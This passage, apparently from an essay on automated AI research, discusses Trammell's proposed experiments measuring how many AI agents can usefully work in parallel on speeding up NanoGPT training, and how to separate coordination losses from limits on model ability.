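Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making NanoGPT, Karpathy's earlier small language-model project, cheaper to train. Researchers would measure how much progress each group made in a fixed period and find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way. They would then improve the agents' tools for working together and see how much that size changed.

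Measuring that movement is the most valuable part, because it would help to estimate φ. The pandoc test went up to 1,024 agents but didn't compare better and worse ways of organizing them. The tests in which ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 suggest that organization alone can move the point a long way.

Extra agents may also add little because the easy improvements are already gone, so the experiment has to separate this effect from the losses caused by working in parallel. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones. If every group of more than 100 agents soon found all the improvements to NanoGPT that the model was capable of finding, a group of 1,000 would end with the same score as the smaller ones. The result would look like a limit on coordination when it was really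 a limit on the model's ability. Experimenters could check by letting a small group work for much longer. If it stopped at the same score, the model's ability was the limit. Measuring how long each group takes to reach a score that all of them can reach would avoid much of the problem.

Trammell's paper also suggests a study that needs no agents, using the record of improvements people already made to NanoGPT. If two changes each cut training time by 10% on their own and by 19% together, they are separable, and two teams could have found them at the same time. If the second change helps only once the first is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order. A record full of separable changes would support Patel's view that many copies can usefully work at once.

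Forecasters would learn more from either study about coordination than about experiments. A NanoGPT training run takes minutes, so agents can go through many rounds of experiments in a day. A company that must test ideas on much larger models may wait days or weeks for each result, so its ceiling could be lower than the one measured on NanoGPT, however well its agents work together.
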